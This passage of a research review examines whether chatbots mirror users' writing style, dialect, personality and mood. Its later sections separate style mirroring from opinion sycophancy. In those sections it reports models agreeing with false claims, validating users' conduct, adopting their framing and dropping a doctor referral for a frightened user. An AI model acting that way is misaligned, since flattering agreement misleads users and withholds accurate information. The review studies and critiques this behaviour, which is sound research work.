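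The evidence that adaptation does harm is weaker than it looks from these figures. The researchers compared the two versions on seven main outcomes, which raises the probability that at least one difference would be significant by chance. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from .05 to about .007, and none of the seven differences meets that threshold. Still, none of the results support the prediction that an adaptive style raises trust or rapport.

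Brandt and Wang attribute the result to the adaptive chatbot seeming to have an unstable personality. Someone who is casual in one message and formal in the next is hard to get to know, so the result fits what expectancy violation theory predicts. The chatbot also gave no sign that it was adapting, so users could not make sense of any change they noticed. The researchers recommend that designers limit how much the style can change, spread changes over several turns, and let users see or control them.

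This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no two versions of the chatbot differed only in stability. The survey included a question about whether the chatbot's style was consistent, and the answers could have helped test the account, but Brandt and Wang report only the ratings of how adaptive it seemed.

The main objection to the study is that the adaptive chatbot's average LSM scores were not significantly higher than the fixed version's, so it did not clearly match its users more closely. Scores fell over the conversation with the fixed version and held up better with the adaptive one, but the difference was only about 0.006 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1.

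The scores were so close partly because the software measured the rates of particular kinds of word but gave the model only a broad description of tone. An instruction to sound casual doesn't specify how many articles or prepositions to use. The fixed version probably adjusted to its users too, since language models tend to do so from their first reply without any instruction. The experiment therefore compares a fixed instruction about tone with a changing one, and it can't show what closer matching would do.

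Brandt and Wang also suggest that the adaptive chatbot may have overaccommodated, or adjusted more than users wanted. The similar LSM scores are evidence against this for function words, but a model told to be casual could still overdo its slang or jokes. If instability is the problem, users should accept even strong imitation as long as it stays constant. Constant imitation would still annoy them if the problem is overaccommodation, and the chatbot would need to copy them less.

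An experiment on mixed language gives some independent support to the idea that people want consistency. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) describes a chatbot that used both Spanish and English while working with people on a map task. Participants generally enjoyed this when the switches were predictable. When the chatbot switched at random or produced ungrammatical phrases such as "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and were less successful at it. However, random switching is a more extreme change than going from casual to formal English, and may also have made the chatbot harder to understand.

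### Friendliness without matching

The two versions in *The Adaptation Paradox* may also have differed in warmth. The fixed instruction always asked for a friendly tone, while the adaptive instruction depended on the user, so people who wrote curtly may have got a less friendly chatbot. If so, participants could have preferred the fixed version because it was nicer.

*Mind the Style* shows that friendliness can raise satisfaction even when the chatbot doesn't match the user's style. The researchers randomly assigned 312 people a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot to help them find an embassy on a city map. Average satisfaction with the conversation was 101.87 for the friendly version and 95.86 for the direct one, on a scale from 19 to 133. This difference (*d* = 0.36) is almost the same size as the advantage of the fixed style in Brandt and Wang's experiment. A difference in warmth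 could therefore be large enough to explain their result by itself, though nobody has shown that it does.

About 76% of people with the friendly chatbot found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct one. The difference may not be due to tone, because the friendly version also repeated directions when people seemed confused and sometimes added remarks about nearby landmarks. Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot, and they had the highest success rate.

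The experiment had no trust scale, but answers to its other questions suggest that a pleasant conversation need not make a chatbot seem more useful. Participants did not rate the friendly version as significantly more helpful or natural than the direct one. People who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than people who didn't, after controlling for the chatbot's style, the user's gender and how often they used chatbots. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of trust in the chatbot's competence.

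### Dialect and slang

People may not notice when a chatbot matches their function words, but they are likely to notice when it copies their dialect. Dialects and slang are also part of a group's identity, so an outsider who adopts them can seem to be mocking the group.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use Queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a suggestion from an AI assistant or work out the answer themselves. The assistant used standard American English for one video and the participant's own dialect or slang for the other.

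The researchers expected participants to trust and rely on the matching assistant more. The table shows the effect sizes (*d*) among the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect or slang.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Higher for standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| **Reliance** (suggestions accepted) | Higher for standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |
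| **Satisfaction** | Higher for standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| **Frustration** | Higher for the dialect (0.21) | Higher for the slang (0.245) |
| **Social presence** (feeling of connection) | No significant difference | Higher for the slang (0.23) |
| **Overall preference** | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |

Matching did not raise trust in either group, and among speakers of African American English it lowered trust slightly. This evidence is better than that from the voice experiments, because the sample was much larger and each person used both versions in a balanced order. The researchers also controlled warmth and content more carefully than Brandt and Wang did. They wrote suggestions that combined a friendly phrase with a moderately confident one, then had GPT-4 translate them into the dialect or slang. They used only phrases that raters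 recognised as authentic.

Participants' comments suggest several reasons for the results. One speaker of African American English said the assistant's dialect "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of an AI using it, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Some people regarded the dialect as improper English, which suggests its low social prestige affected how competent the assistant seemed. The most common remark about the standard English version was that it was easy to understand.

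Complaints about exaggeration were more common among Queer slang speakers, and they fit the overaccommodation explanation well. One participant said, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly." Chatbots can exaggerate a style in this way, as the small model that Kou and colleagues trained did at first with Singlish.

Basoah and colleagues classed only 1.4% of comments from speakers of African American English and 5.3% of those from Queer slang speakers as complaints that the imitation was disrespectful. Among Queer slang speakers, 32% of comments expressed positive emotions about the slang, including one from a person who enjoyed being called "diva".

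The experiment is also a limited test of mirroring. Participants clicked buttons and never wrote to the assistant, so it matched a dialect associated with their group rather than their own writing. Someone may use a dialect with friends but not want it from software that helps with a quiz. Language models also often write African American English badly, so some participants may have objected to a clumsy imitation but might have accepted a better one.

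### Mixing two languages

Many multilingual people mix languages in conversation, and they seem to welcome a chatbot that does the same. In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) studied 91 people in India, most of them fluent in Hindi as well as English. Each participant chatted first with an English-only chatbot, then with one that mixed Hindi into its English. An existing English chatbot supplied the content for both, and trained linguists rephrased its replies for the mixed version.

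On seven-point scales, participants rated the mixing chatbots higher than the English one, with averages of 5.28 versus 4.46 for conversational ability and 5.24 versus 4.39 for human-likeness. About half (53%) said the mixing improved their opinion of the chatbot, while 13% said it worsened it, complaining of informality, awkward sentences and too much mixing.

The English chatbot always came first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or novelty. Bawa and colleagues chose this order because they thought people who had used a Hindi-speaking chatbot could no longer judge an English one fairly. They also did not measure trust.

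The study can also help separate the effect of matching a user's style from the effect of adapting to it. Half the participants got a chatbot that mixed Hindi into every reply. The other half got one that began in English, introduced a little Hindi and continued only if the user joined in. Among the 64 participants who mixed languages themselves, the chatbot that always mixed scored 5.5 for human-likeness and the adaptive one 5.38. Ratings of the adaptive chatbot varied slightly less, which Bawa and colleagues take as weak evidence in its favour. They recommend it as the safer choice when a designer doesn't know the user's preferences.

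*User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems* (Bawa, Choudhury and Bali, 2018), an earlier study of chatbots that switch languages, identified three groups of users with different attitudes to switching. Users' preferences depended on how fluently the chatbot mixed languages and whether it could respond in kind when the user mixed them.

The right language for one person can change with the topic. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole. The students wrote to a chatbot mostly in English, but the share of messages in Spanish or the Creole rose from 15% in a conversation about university to 24% in one about local food and culture. They usually changed language between messages and rarely within one, so a chatbot that mixed their languages in every sentence would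 not have matched them. The students reported being no less comfortable switching languages with the chatbot than with a person.

Several differences could explain why participants welcomed Hindi in Bawa's study but African American English did badly in Basoah's. Human linguists wrote the Hindi, while GPT-4 wrote the African American English. The Indian participants were having a casual chat, while the American ones were trying to answer factual questions. People may also hear mixed Hindi and English as friendly but an AI's African American English as a stereotype. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so a result about one community's language is a poor guide to another's.

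### Rapport without trust

Researchers have studied the second step of the argument, from rapport to trust, less than the first. In the experiment with Queer slang, participants felt more connected to the assistant that used it but did not trust it more. Social presence is not quite the same as rapport, but the result suggests that a chatbot can feel more like company without seeming more dependable.

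*The Adaptation Paradox* gives another example, from a part of its experiment unrelated to language. Participants either designed a picture to represent the chatbot by typing a description, chose a ready-made picture of an animal, or saw no picture. People who designed their own reported more rapport than people who chose a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5), though not significantly more than people who saw no picture. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = .089). The result shows that researchers can't assume trust has risen because rapport has. It doesn't show that rapport is irrelevant to trust, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect.

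Some earlier evidence connects rapport-building to trust, but only for certain people. Hoegen and colleagues describe an experiment in which extroverted participants found REA, an animated estate agent, more trustworthy when it made small talk.

The questionnaires can make rapport and trust appear more closely connected than they are. Brandt and Wang's survey measured rapport by asking whether the chatbot cared about what the user had to say, and trust partly by asking whether it seemed to have the user's best interests at heart. Someone who agrees with one of these statements will probably agree with the other, because both concern affective trust. The trust scale also covered whether the chatbot was reliable, capable and honest. If a style made a chatbot seem kinder but less capable, the two changes could cancel out in the average trust score.

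### What a clean test would need

A clean test would compare chatbots that differ measurably in how closely they match the user's style and in nothing else. Even a measurable difference is hard to produce. Buckley McMahon had 20 people debate two chatbots, one instructed to copy their wording and the other to avoid it, but average language style matching (LSM) rose only from 0.523 to 0.579, and trust did not differ significantly (3.08 against 2.79 out of 5). Researchers should therefore check how closely the replies match the user's style before they interpret the trust ratings.

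To keep warmth constant, a study needs a better comparison than a chatbot with a single default style. A matching chatbot might lose to a friendly default because people like friendliness, or beat a stiff one because people dislike stiffness. A fairer study would give half of the participants a chatbot that copies their own style and the other half one that copies another participant's style. Both groups would then get a similar mix of chatty, terse, formal and casual chatbots, and would differ systematically only in whose style the chatbot copied.

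Even with this design, matching a user's style can make replies less warm, because a model that copies a curt user will also be curt. One solution is to match features such as formality, sentence structure and function words while keeping the emotional tone the same for everyone. Independent raters could then check that the two groups' replies were equally warm.

The content must also stay the same, which is difficult. In the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, the chattier weather replies included advice about clothes, so a chatty user got more information as well as a different style. Bawa and colleagues point out that some styles can't be separated from content. "K" and "It's okay" mean much the same thing, but "this place is great" and "this place isn't great" differ in sentiment and in what they claim. A practical approach is to generate the content of each reply first, have a model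 rephrase it in the required style, and check that the rephrasing hasn't added or removed claims.

To test the instability explanation, the experiment would need to compare a chatbot that settles on the user's style after the first few messages with one that keeps adjusting after every message. If people trusted the steady version more, even though both matched them equally well on average, instability would be the likely cause.

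The experiment would also need many participants. Basoah and colleagues found that dialect affected trust by about 0.2 standard deviations. Eder and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 people to detect an effect of that size. Brandt and Wang had 162, and Hoegen and colleagues had 30.

Finally, participants should rate the chatbot's competence and its care for them separately, and decide whether to accept its answers, some of which should be wrong. Researchers could then see whether matching makes people more willing to accept good advice, or just less likely to notice mistakes.

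## Whether people prefer a model with their own personality

A chatbot can use pronouns and articles at the same rate as its user without seeming anything like that person, so persona mirroring needs its own evidence. That evidence must show a model's measured traits, mood or claimed identity moving toward the user's without an instruction to do so. Many chatbots are cheerful with everyone, so a cheerful chatbot talking to a cheerful user isn't enough. Researchers have to show that the same model changes in different directions with different users. Few have tried, and most who did used simulated users.

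### Personality tests before and after a conversation

In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) gave chatbots a personality test before and after a conversation. The test measures the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and openness to experience. It has 50 statements, such as "I am relaxed most of the time", and scores each trait from 10 to 50.

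GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. In each conversation it had one of 100 strong personalities, such as "chronically cynical", and a situation, such as complaining to a company. The chatbot had a helping role but no instructions about its personality. After each side had ten turns, the chatbot took the test again with the conversation still in its context (the text a model can read when it answers). The researchers ran 1,000 conversations with each of seven models as the chatbot.

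The chatbots' scores tended to follow the user's personality. The correlation between the user's score on a trait and the change in the chatbot's score on that trait averaged 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness, 0.31 for extraversion and 0.27 for openness. It was weakest for emotional stability. In longer conversations with one of the models, most of the change came in the first few exchanges, similar to the pattern for style copying. Telling GPT-4o mini not to imitate the user did not significantly reduce the effect.

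However, chatbots also scored as more agreeable after talking to emotionally unstable users than after talking to stable ones (the correlation between users' emotional stability and chatbots' agreeableness was −0.30). They seem to have responded to upset users with sympathy, reacting to the users' personalities rather than copying them.

The positive correlations show that the user's personality affects the chatbot's scores, but not that the chatbot becomes more like the user. Suppose the chatbot's agreeableness rises by five points with a warm user and by one point with a cynic. The correlation would be positive even though the chatbot had become less like the cynic.

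The second test may also partly reflect the user's messages. A model that has just read ten complaints might answer the statement about being relaxed differently, even if its own replies stayed calm. To rule this out, people could rate the chatbot's replies without seeing the user's messages, but Xing and colleagues did not collect human ratings.

They did check 600 real conversations from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs that Blevins used. They gave GPT-4o mini each conversation as if it had been the chatbot, then had it take the test. Its scores again tended to follow the user's, most clearly for extraversion (a correlation of 0.38). But the users had never taken a personality test, so GPT-4o mini also estimated their traits from the same transcripts. A lively conversation could raise both scores even if only one side was lively. The real conversations therefore add little to the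 simulations, which remain the main evidence that models mirror personality.

### Drift without mirroring

A model's persona can change during a conversation without becoming more like the user's. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of AI agents discuss 36 personal questions and gave them psychological questionnaires at three points. Larger models changed more, and assigning a persona did not reliably keep them stable. The researchers measured how much the agents changed, not whether they became more alike.

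Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant character from other characters. The model kept its assistant character when a simulated user asked about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This drift doesn't necessarily mean that the model began to sound like its user.

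Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, came closer to measuring how agents move toward a partner. They gave each agent a creative or an analytical persona, and the two groups' language became more similar after they interacted. The creative agents adapted more than the analytical ones. But how well an agent kept its persona depended more on which persona it had than on whether it had interacted with anyone.

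Conversations between models are also a poor guide to conversations with people. According to one account in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a model without a human partner settles into the character that its training reinforced most. Two instances of the same model could therefore become more alike without either one mirroring the other.

### Emotional tone in companion chats

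*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) measured how companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, mirror their users' moods. The researchers collected over 30,000 screenshots of conversations that real users had posted on Reddit, and used software to score each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. They then estimated how much each emotion in the chatbot's reply rose with the same emotion in the user's previous message. The slope was 0.33 for joy, 0.31 for love, 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. On average, a message that scored 0.5 higher on joy drew a reply that scored about 0.17 higher.

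These chatbots partly followed their users' moods, and followed joy and love more than anger. Overall, they expressed less anger and disgust than their users, and more joy and optimism. The figures don't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots amplify users' emotions. They show that the chatbots' anger rose above its own average after an angry message, not that it exceeded the user's anger.

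For seven of the eight emotions, users were usually the first to express the emotion strongly, which suggests that they set the tone. But the screenshots averaged only five or six turns, and people tend to post conversations that are funny or shocking, so typical chats may contain less mirroring.

You also can't tell from emotion scores whether two speakers share a mood. In one screenshot, a user swore at a chatbot, and it screamed back in rage. Both messages are angry, but the chatbot was playing someone under attack, and few people would call that taking on the user's mood.

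*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users with assigned personas talked to Replika, so the results don't depend on what people choose to post. The users' messages were most often neutral, approving, desiring or confused, while the emotion Replika expressed most often was curiosity, which encourages users to keep talking whatever their mood.

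A chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without copying it, for example by writing "that sounds frightening" in a calm tone. Such acknowledgement may matter more to users than mimicry. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) studied an AI counsellor in virtual reality. Replies that reflected the emotional meaning of participants' words had the clearest effect on their ratings of the counsellor's empathy. Mimicking participants' behaviour did not directly raise those ratings.

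### Three experiments with assigned personalities

Researchers can more easily test whether people like a model with their own personality, because they can assign the model's personality. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. OneReach.ai, whose chatbot platform the experiments used, funded some of the work, and one of the researchers advises the company.

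Each participant chatted with two versions of a model in random order, knowing that both were AI. In the first two experiments, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in one trait, and participants reported their own level of that trait afterwards. In the third, participants took a Big Five test before chatting. The researchers then gave one version of GPT-4.1 the participant's profile and the other its inverse, which they made by scoring each trait from −2 to 2 and reversing the sign.

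The outcome was affiliation, the average of six ratings from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Participants rated whether they were similar to the model, enjoyed the conversation, would chat again and thought the model understood them. They also rated whether the model felt different from them and whether it felt distant, and the researchers reversed these two scores.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
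|---|---|---|---|
| **People analysed** | 89 | 97 | 100 |
| **Versions of the model** | Anxious or not anxious | Extroverted or introverted | Participant's own profile or its inverse |
| **Affiliation overall** | Higher for the non-anxious version (*d* = 0.62) | No significant difference (*d* = 0.14) | Higher for the participant's own profile (*d* = 0.57) |
| **Correlation between the participant's trait and affiliation with the version that had it** | 0.30 with the anxious version | 0.28 with the extroverted version | Not tested |
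| **Correlation between the participant's trait and affiliation with the version that lacked it** | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | Not tested |

In both of the first two experiments, a participant's own trait predicted the difference between their two affiliation scores. The correlation was 0.21 for extroversion (p = .035, equivalent to a *d* of 0.44). For anxiety, the reported correlation is 0.22, but the reported p-value (.009) and effect size (*d* = 0.57) fit a correlation of about 0.27.

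In the first experiment, participants as a whole felt much closer to the non-anxious model than to the anxious one, with average scores of 0.61 and −0.20. The correlation shows that this gap was smaller for more anxious people, but not that it reversed, so anxious people may not have preferred the anxious model.

The similarity effect was also one-sided. If people are generally drawn to similar models, introverts should have felt closer to the introverted version than extroverts did, but the correlation was close to zero. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are hard to convey in a short written chat. They may be right, but Eder and colleagues found that introverts rated an introverted model as less trustworthy, which similarity-attraction theory can't easily explain.

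The third experiment is the strongest because the researchers registered their main prediction in advance and gave each person a model that matched their full profile. 64% of participants felt closer to this model than to the one with the inverse profile. The preference was larger for people whose profile was further from its inverse (p = .045). This makes sense, since someone who scored near 0 on every trait would get two almost identical models.

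### Similar or simply nicer?

The model with the participant's own profile also sent more positive messages than the model with the inverse profile (*d* = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (*d* = 0.74). This is probably because most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, responsible and emotionally stable, so inverting an average profile produces a disagreeable, careless and anxious chatbot. Many people would rather talk to the more pleasant chatbot even if they resembled neither.

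In the first experiment, the researchers did not fit the model to the participant, and the more positive version still had an advantage of 0.62 standard deviations. That is slightly more than the 0.57 for the participant's own profile in the third experiment, so positivity could account for that whole result. Positivity probably doesn't explain the correlations in the first two experiments, because everyone in them chatted with the same two versions. The evidence for a pure similarity effect therefore comes mainly from those two modest correlations.

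As with writing style, a fairer test would compare a participant's own profile with another participant's.

Part of the effect also comes from how affiliation was measured. For two of the six ratings, participants judged directly whether the model was similar to or different from them. Someone who noticed the resemblance but felt indifferent to it would still have a higher affiliation score. If matching raised those two ratings by one point each and didn't change the other four, affiliation would rise by a third of a point.

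Castiello and colleagues link the result of the second experiment mainly to the ratings of similarity and difference. In the third, they report that the matching model also did better on understanding, distance and willingness to chat again, but they don't mention enjoyment. The affiliation score correlated at 0.89 with an established measure of connection in conversations, among about 50 people, so it seems to capture a feeling of connection. A purer test would still leave out the ratings of similarity and difference.

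Participants also wrote more positively (*d* = 0.28) and less negatively (*d* = 0.51) to the model with their own profile, which may be another sign of affiliation. But they may just have been matching the tone of a more positive chatbot. In the first experiment, people also wrote more positively to the non-anxious model, regardless of how anxious they were themselves.

All three experiments test matching rather than adaptation, because the researchers fixed the model's personality in advance. In the first two, they also limited the model's memory to its instructions and the last eight turns, partly to keep it from drifting toward the participant's language. They dropped this limit for GPT-4.1, which had followed instructions better in pilot tests. The limit suggests that persona mirroring was a practical concern with GPT-4, but the researchers don't report how much the model drifted without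 it.

### Trust and preferred style

In their summary of the research, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, Castiello and colleagues suggest that a model tuned to mirror a person's psychology could increase trust in areas such as healthcare, but they did not measure trust. A patient might feel close to an anxious chatbot because it sounds as worried as they are, and doubt its medical advice for the same reason.

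In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), 150 people planned a trip with an assistant that expressed all of the Big Five traits at a low, medium or high level. People trusted the medium assistant more than the low one. Participants whose own personality profile was closer to their assistant's also tended to give better ratings.

But the researchers assigned only the assistants, and similarity also depended on each user's own personality. People with middling scores were most similar to the medium assistant, which was also the most popular overall. Its general popularity might therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of similarity.

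The earlier studies that Rahman and Desai review had mixed results. One experiment found that people tended to favour a character whose personality complemented theirs. Another found no significant benefit from matching a health assistant's Big Five profile to the user's. A third tested three traits and found significant effects mainly for extraversion.

The best personality may also depend on the task. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had 26 people use extraverted, conscientious or neutral assistants to plan a holiday, choose a phone and check claims about a detox diet. Which assistant people trusted and were willing to delegate to varied with the task, and none did best overall. Most participants were young men with a computing background, and each completed only three tasks, so the study can't establish which style suits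 which task. But it gives some reason to doubt that one match between user and model would suit every task.

People may not want a model to write in the style associated with their own personality. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) let people adjust an answer until they liked it, using sliders for nine features, including friendliness, complexity and figurative language. More extraverted users preferred less friendly and less detailed answers, whereas similarity-attraction theory would predict that they prefer friendlier ones. More neurotic users preferred less authoritative and more figurative answers.

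These results are preliminary. Ten people took part and provided 162 usable choices. Choices by the same person are not independent, and the researchers tested nine features against each of six traits, so some of the patterns are probably due to chance. The questions also asked for information, such as why people share memes. An extravert might enjoy a chatty companion, as in Castiello's second experiment, but want a brief answer to such a question.

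### When the user changes

A user and a model can also become more alike because the user changes. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 people talk to GPT-4o, with its default personality, for 5 to 15 minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged its ratings.

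They measured the distance between a person and the model by adding up the differences on all 20 traits, counting 100 percentage points as 1. Overall, the distance fell by 0.251 (*d* = 0.509). It fell from 4.19 to 3.83 with personal topics and from 4.55 to 4.38 with impersonal topics, but only the drop with personal topics was statistically significant.

The change is smaller than the effect size suggests, since a fall of 0.36 across 20 traits is less than two percentage points per trait. Still, 72% of the people who discussed personal topics reported no change in how they saw themselves, so a shift of this kind may be hard to notice. Self-descriptions moved further toward the model in longer conversations (a correlation of 0.245) and among people who enjoyed the conversation more. Participants who discussed personal topics also became slightly more similar to each other, as expected if they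 were all moving toward the same model.

The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4o's personality caused the change, because everyone talked to the same model. Talking about dreams and good memories might put people in a better mood and lead them to describe themselves more favourably. If GPT-4o also rates itself favourably, as seems likely, their self-descriptions would move closer to its own without its personality influencing them. Giving different participants models with different personalities would separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues measured self-descriptions right after the chat and regard the change as short-term.

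This possibility matters for Castiello's first two experiments, in which participants described their own anxiety or extroversion only after talking to both models and rating them. Someone who had enjoyed the extroverted model, and had just said it was similar to them, might then have described themselves as more extroverted. That would produce a correlation between extroversion and affiliation even if personality didn't influence which model people liked. The third experiment avoids the problem because participants took the personality test first.

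## Telling style mirroring apart from opinion sycophancy

It can be hard to tell from a single conversation whether a chatbot has copied a user's style or their opinion, because a reply that sounds like the user often agrees with them too.

Stance mirroring can be justified, as when a model changes its answer because the user presented good evidence. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts or the model's own assessment don't support, so measuring it requires a standard for how much agreement or praise was warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only "inappropriate agreement", where the model endorses something that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

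The standard depends on what the model is endorsing.

| Kind of sycophancy | Example | What to compare the reply with |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing with a false claim** | A user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model confirms it | The correct answer, if the model gives it when nobody suggests another |
| **Approving of the user's conduct** | A user asks if they were wrong to skip a friend's wedding, and the model finds no fault | The judgment of people with no stake in the dispute |
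| **Praising the user** | The model calls a routine question brilliant | The quality of the work, or the model's praise for the same work by someone else |
| **Adopting the user's viewpoint on a contested question** | The model supports a tax rise when a liberal asks and opposes it when a conservative asks | The model's answer to a user with the opposite view |

Questions about conduct lack the firm standard that arithmetic has. Researchers often use conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where strangers vote on whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Their verdict is a reasonable benchmark, but it may be wrong because they have heard only one side.

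For contested questions, which have no correct answer, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. A score of 50% is neutral because the model agrees with users as often as it disagrees.

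### Varying style and opinion separately

To separate style mirroring from stance mirroring, a researcher can keep the user's opinion fixed and change their style, then keep the style fixed and change the opinion. Suppose four users ask whether their country should build more nuclear reactors. Two are sceptics and two are supporters, and in each pair one writes formally and the other informally. The researcher collects many replies to each user and scores the replies' wording and position separately.

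| Hypothetical user | Replies that contain slang | Replies that oppose new reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Informal sceptic | 40% | 60% |
| Formal sceptic | 5% | 60% |
| Informal supporter | 40% | 30% |
| Formal supporter | 5% | 30% |

This model mirrors both style and stance, but independently. Changing the user's style changes how often the model uses slang by 35 percentage points but doesn't affect its position, while changing the user's opinion changes how often it opposes reactors by 30 points but doesn't affect its slang. If 75% of replies to the informal sceptic had opposed reactors, the user's style would also be affecting the substance of the answer. A study that measured only agreement with informal users would miss this effect.

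Kou and colleagues ran part of this test by rewriting requests in different dialects, but they scored the style of the replies, not the opinions in them. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, came closer to measuring opinions. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and required a yes or no answer. Some prompts were neutral, such as "Is Luna the better choice?" Others were worded as "Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Parikh tested both options in each decision so that a model's own preference for one option would cancel out.

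On average, models said yes to 48% of the neutral questions, 41% of those with "right?" and 68% of those with "maybe?" Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the tentative version than with the confident one. Part of this gap may come from the meaning of "maybe", because a yes can truthfully mean that either name might be the better choice. Parikh also tried "I should go with Luna, maybe?", which is harder to read that way, and the gap fell from 27 points to 21.

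Newer models tended to resist "right?" more than older ones. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 points less often with "right?" than with the neutral question. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models seem to resist a particular phrasing, not the user's preference. A test that used only "right?" would have made them look much less sycophantic than they are.

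Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when users signalled that they were closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they signalled that they were open to it. This seems to contradict Parikh's finding, but both may be right, because someone can sound unsure and still not want to hear an objection. The two groups of users also made different claims, which could explain some of the difference.

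Neither study varied slang, dialect or formality, and a word such as "maybe" conveys part of the user's opinion as well as their style. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding that models are also more sycophantic when the user's message looks like conversational feedback than when it looks like an evaluation task. The way a user presents a message may therefore affect the substance of the model's answer as well as its style.

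### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks, "Why do they keep covering up accidents at nuclear plants?" A reply that only lists possible motives implies that cover-ups keep happening. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) calls this framing sycophancy, in which the model uncritically adopts the user's framing and so keeps the user from correcting a flawed assumption. This is a matter of stance rather than style, because the assumption would remain if the exchange were rewritten in formal English.

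Nearly every question assumes something, and a model that challenged every assumption would be of little use. Accepting a premise is sycophantic when the premise is false or disputed and the answer depends on it. The framing score in ELEPHANT, a widely used test of social sycophancy, measures whether a model accepts or challenges the user's premise. The score has no correct answer to compare responses with, so it may include some cases in which accepting the premise was reasonable.

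Vocabulary is harder to classify. Opponents of the American estate tax often call it the "death tax". If a user asks when the death tax applies, a model might repeat the phrase and state the rules correctly. Blevins's measure of shared nouns would count this as copied wording, but the phrase also implies an opinion about the tax. A researcher could ask the question with each name and compare the replies. If only the name changes, this is mostly style mirroring. If the "death tax" reply adds arguments about family farms and the "estate tax" reply adds arguments about inequality, the model has taken on a viewpoint. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this perspective sycophancy when it is excessive, and notes that a model can adopt a user's ideological perspective without endorsing it.

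A frightened user might ask whether a lump could be cancer. A model can say gently that most such lumps are harmless and that a doctor should examine this one soon. If it gives a calm user the same odds and advice in plainer words, only the tone has changed. But if it tells the frightened user not to worry and doesn't mention seeing a doctor, the user's fear has changed the medical content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues score replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and they place omission closer to validation than a neutral reply is. Even a complete answer can mislead if heavy reassurance makes the reader miss the warning, so it would help to ask readers what they think they should do next.

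Finally, a model may agree because the user is right, which is not sycophancy. But one correct answer can't show whether the model would have agreed with a mistake. To find out, the researcher has to make the user's claim false, keep everything else the same, and ask again. Counting every agreement as a failure would favour a model that argues with people who are right, which is also a fault.

### Agreement and praise inside the model

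In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism. They compared sycophantic agreement (with a false claim), genuine agreement (with a true one) and exaggerated praise. Their main tests used arithmetic and simple facts, and they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so ignorance alone could not explain a wrong answer.

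As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for examples that contained a behaviour and subtracted the average for examples that did not:

direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

They compared the directions for the three behaviours using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model, sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. These layers seemed to represent agreement but not yet whether the claim was true. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The similarity between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout.

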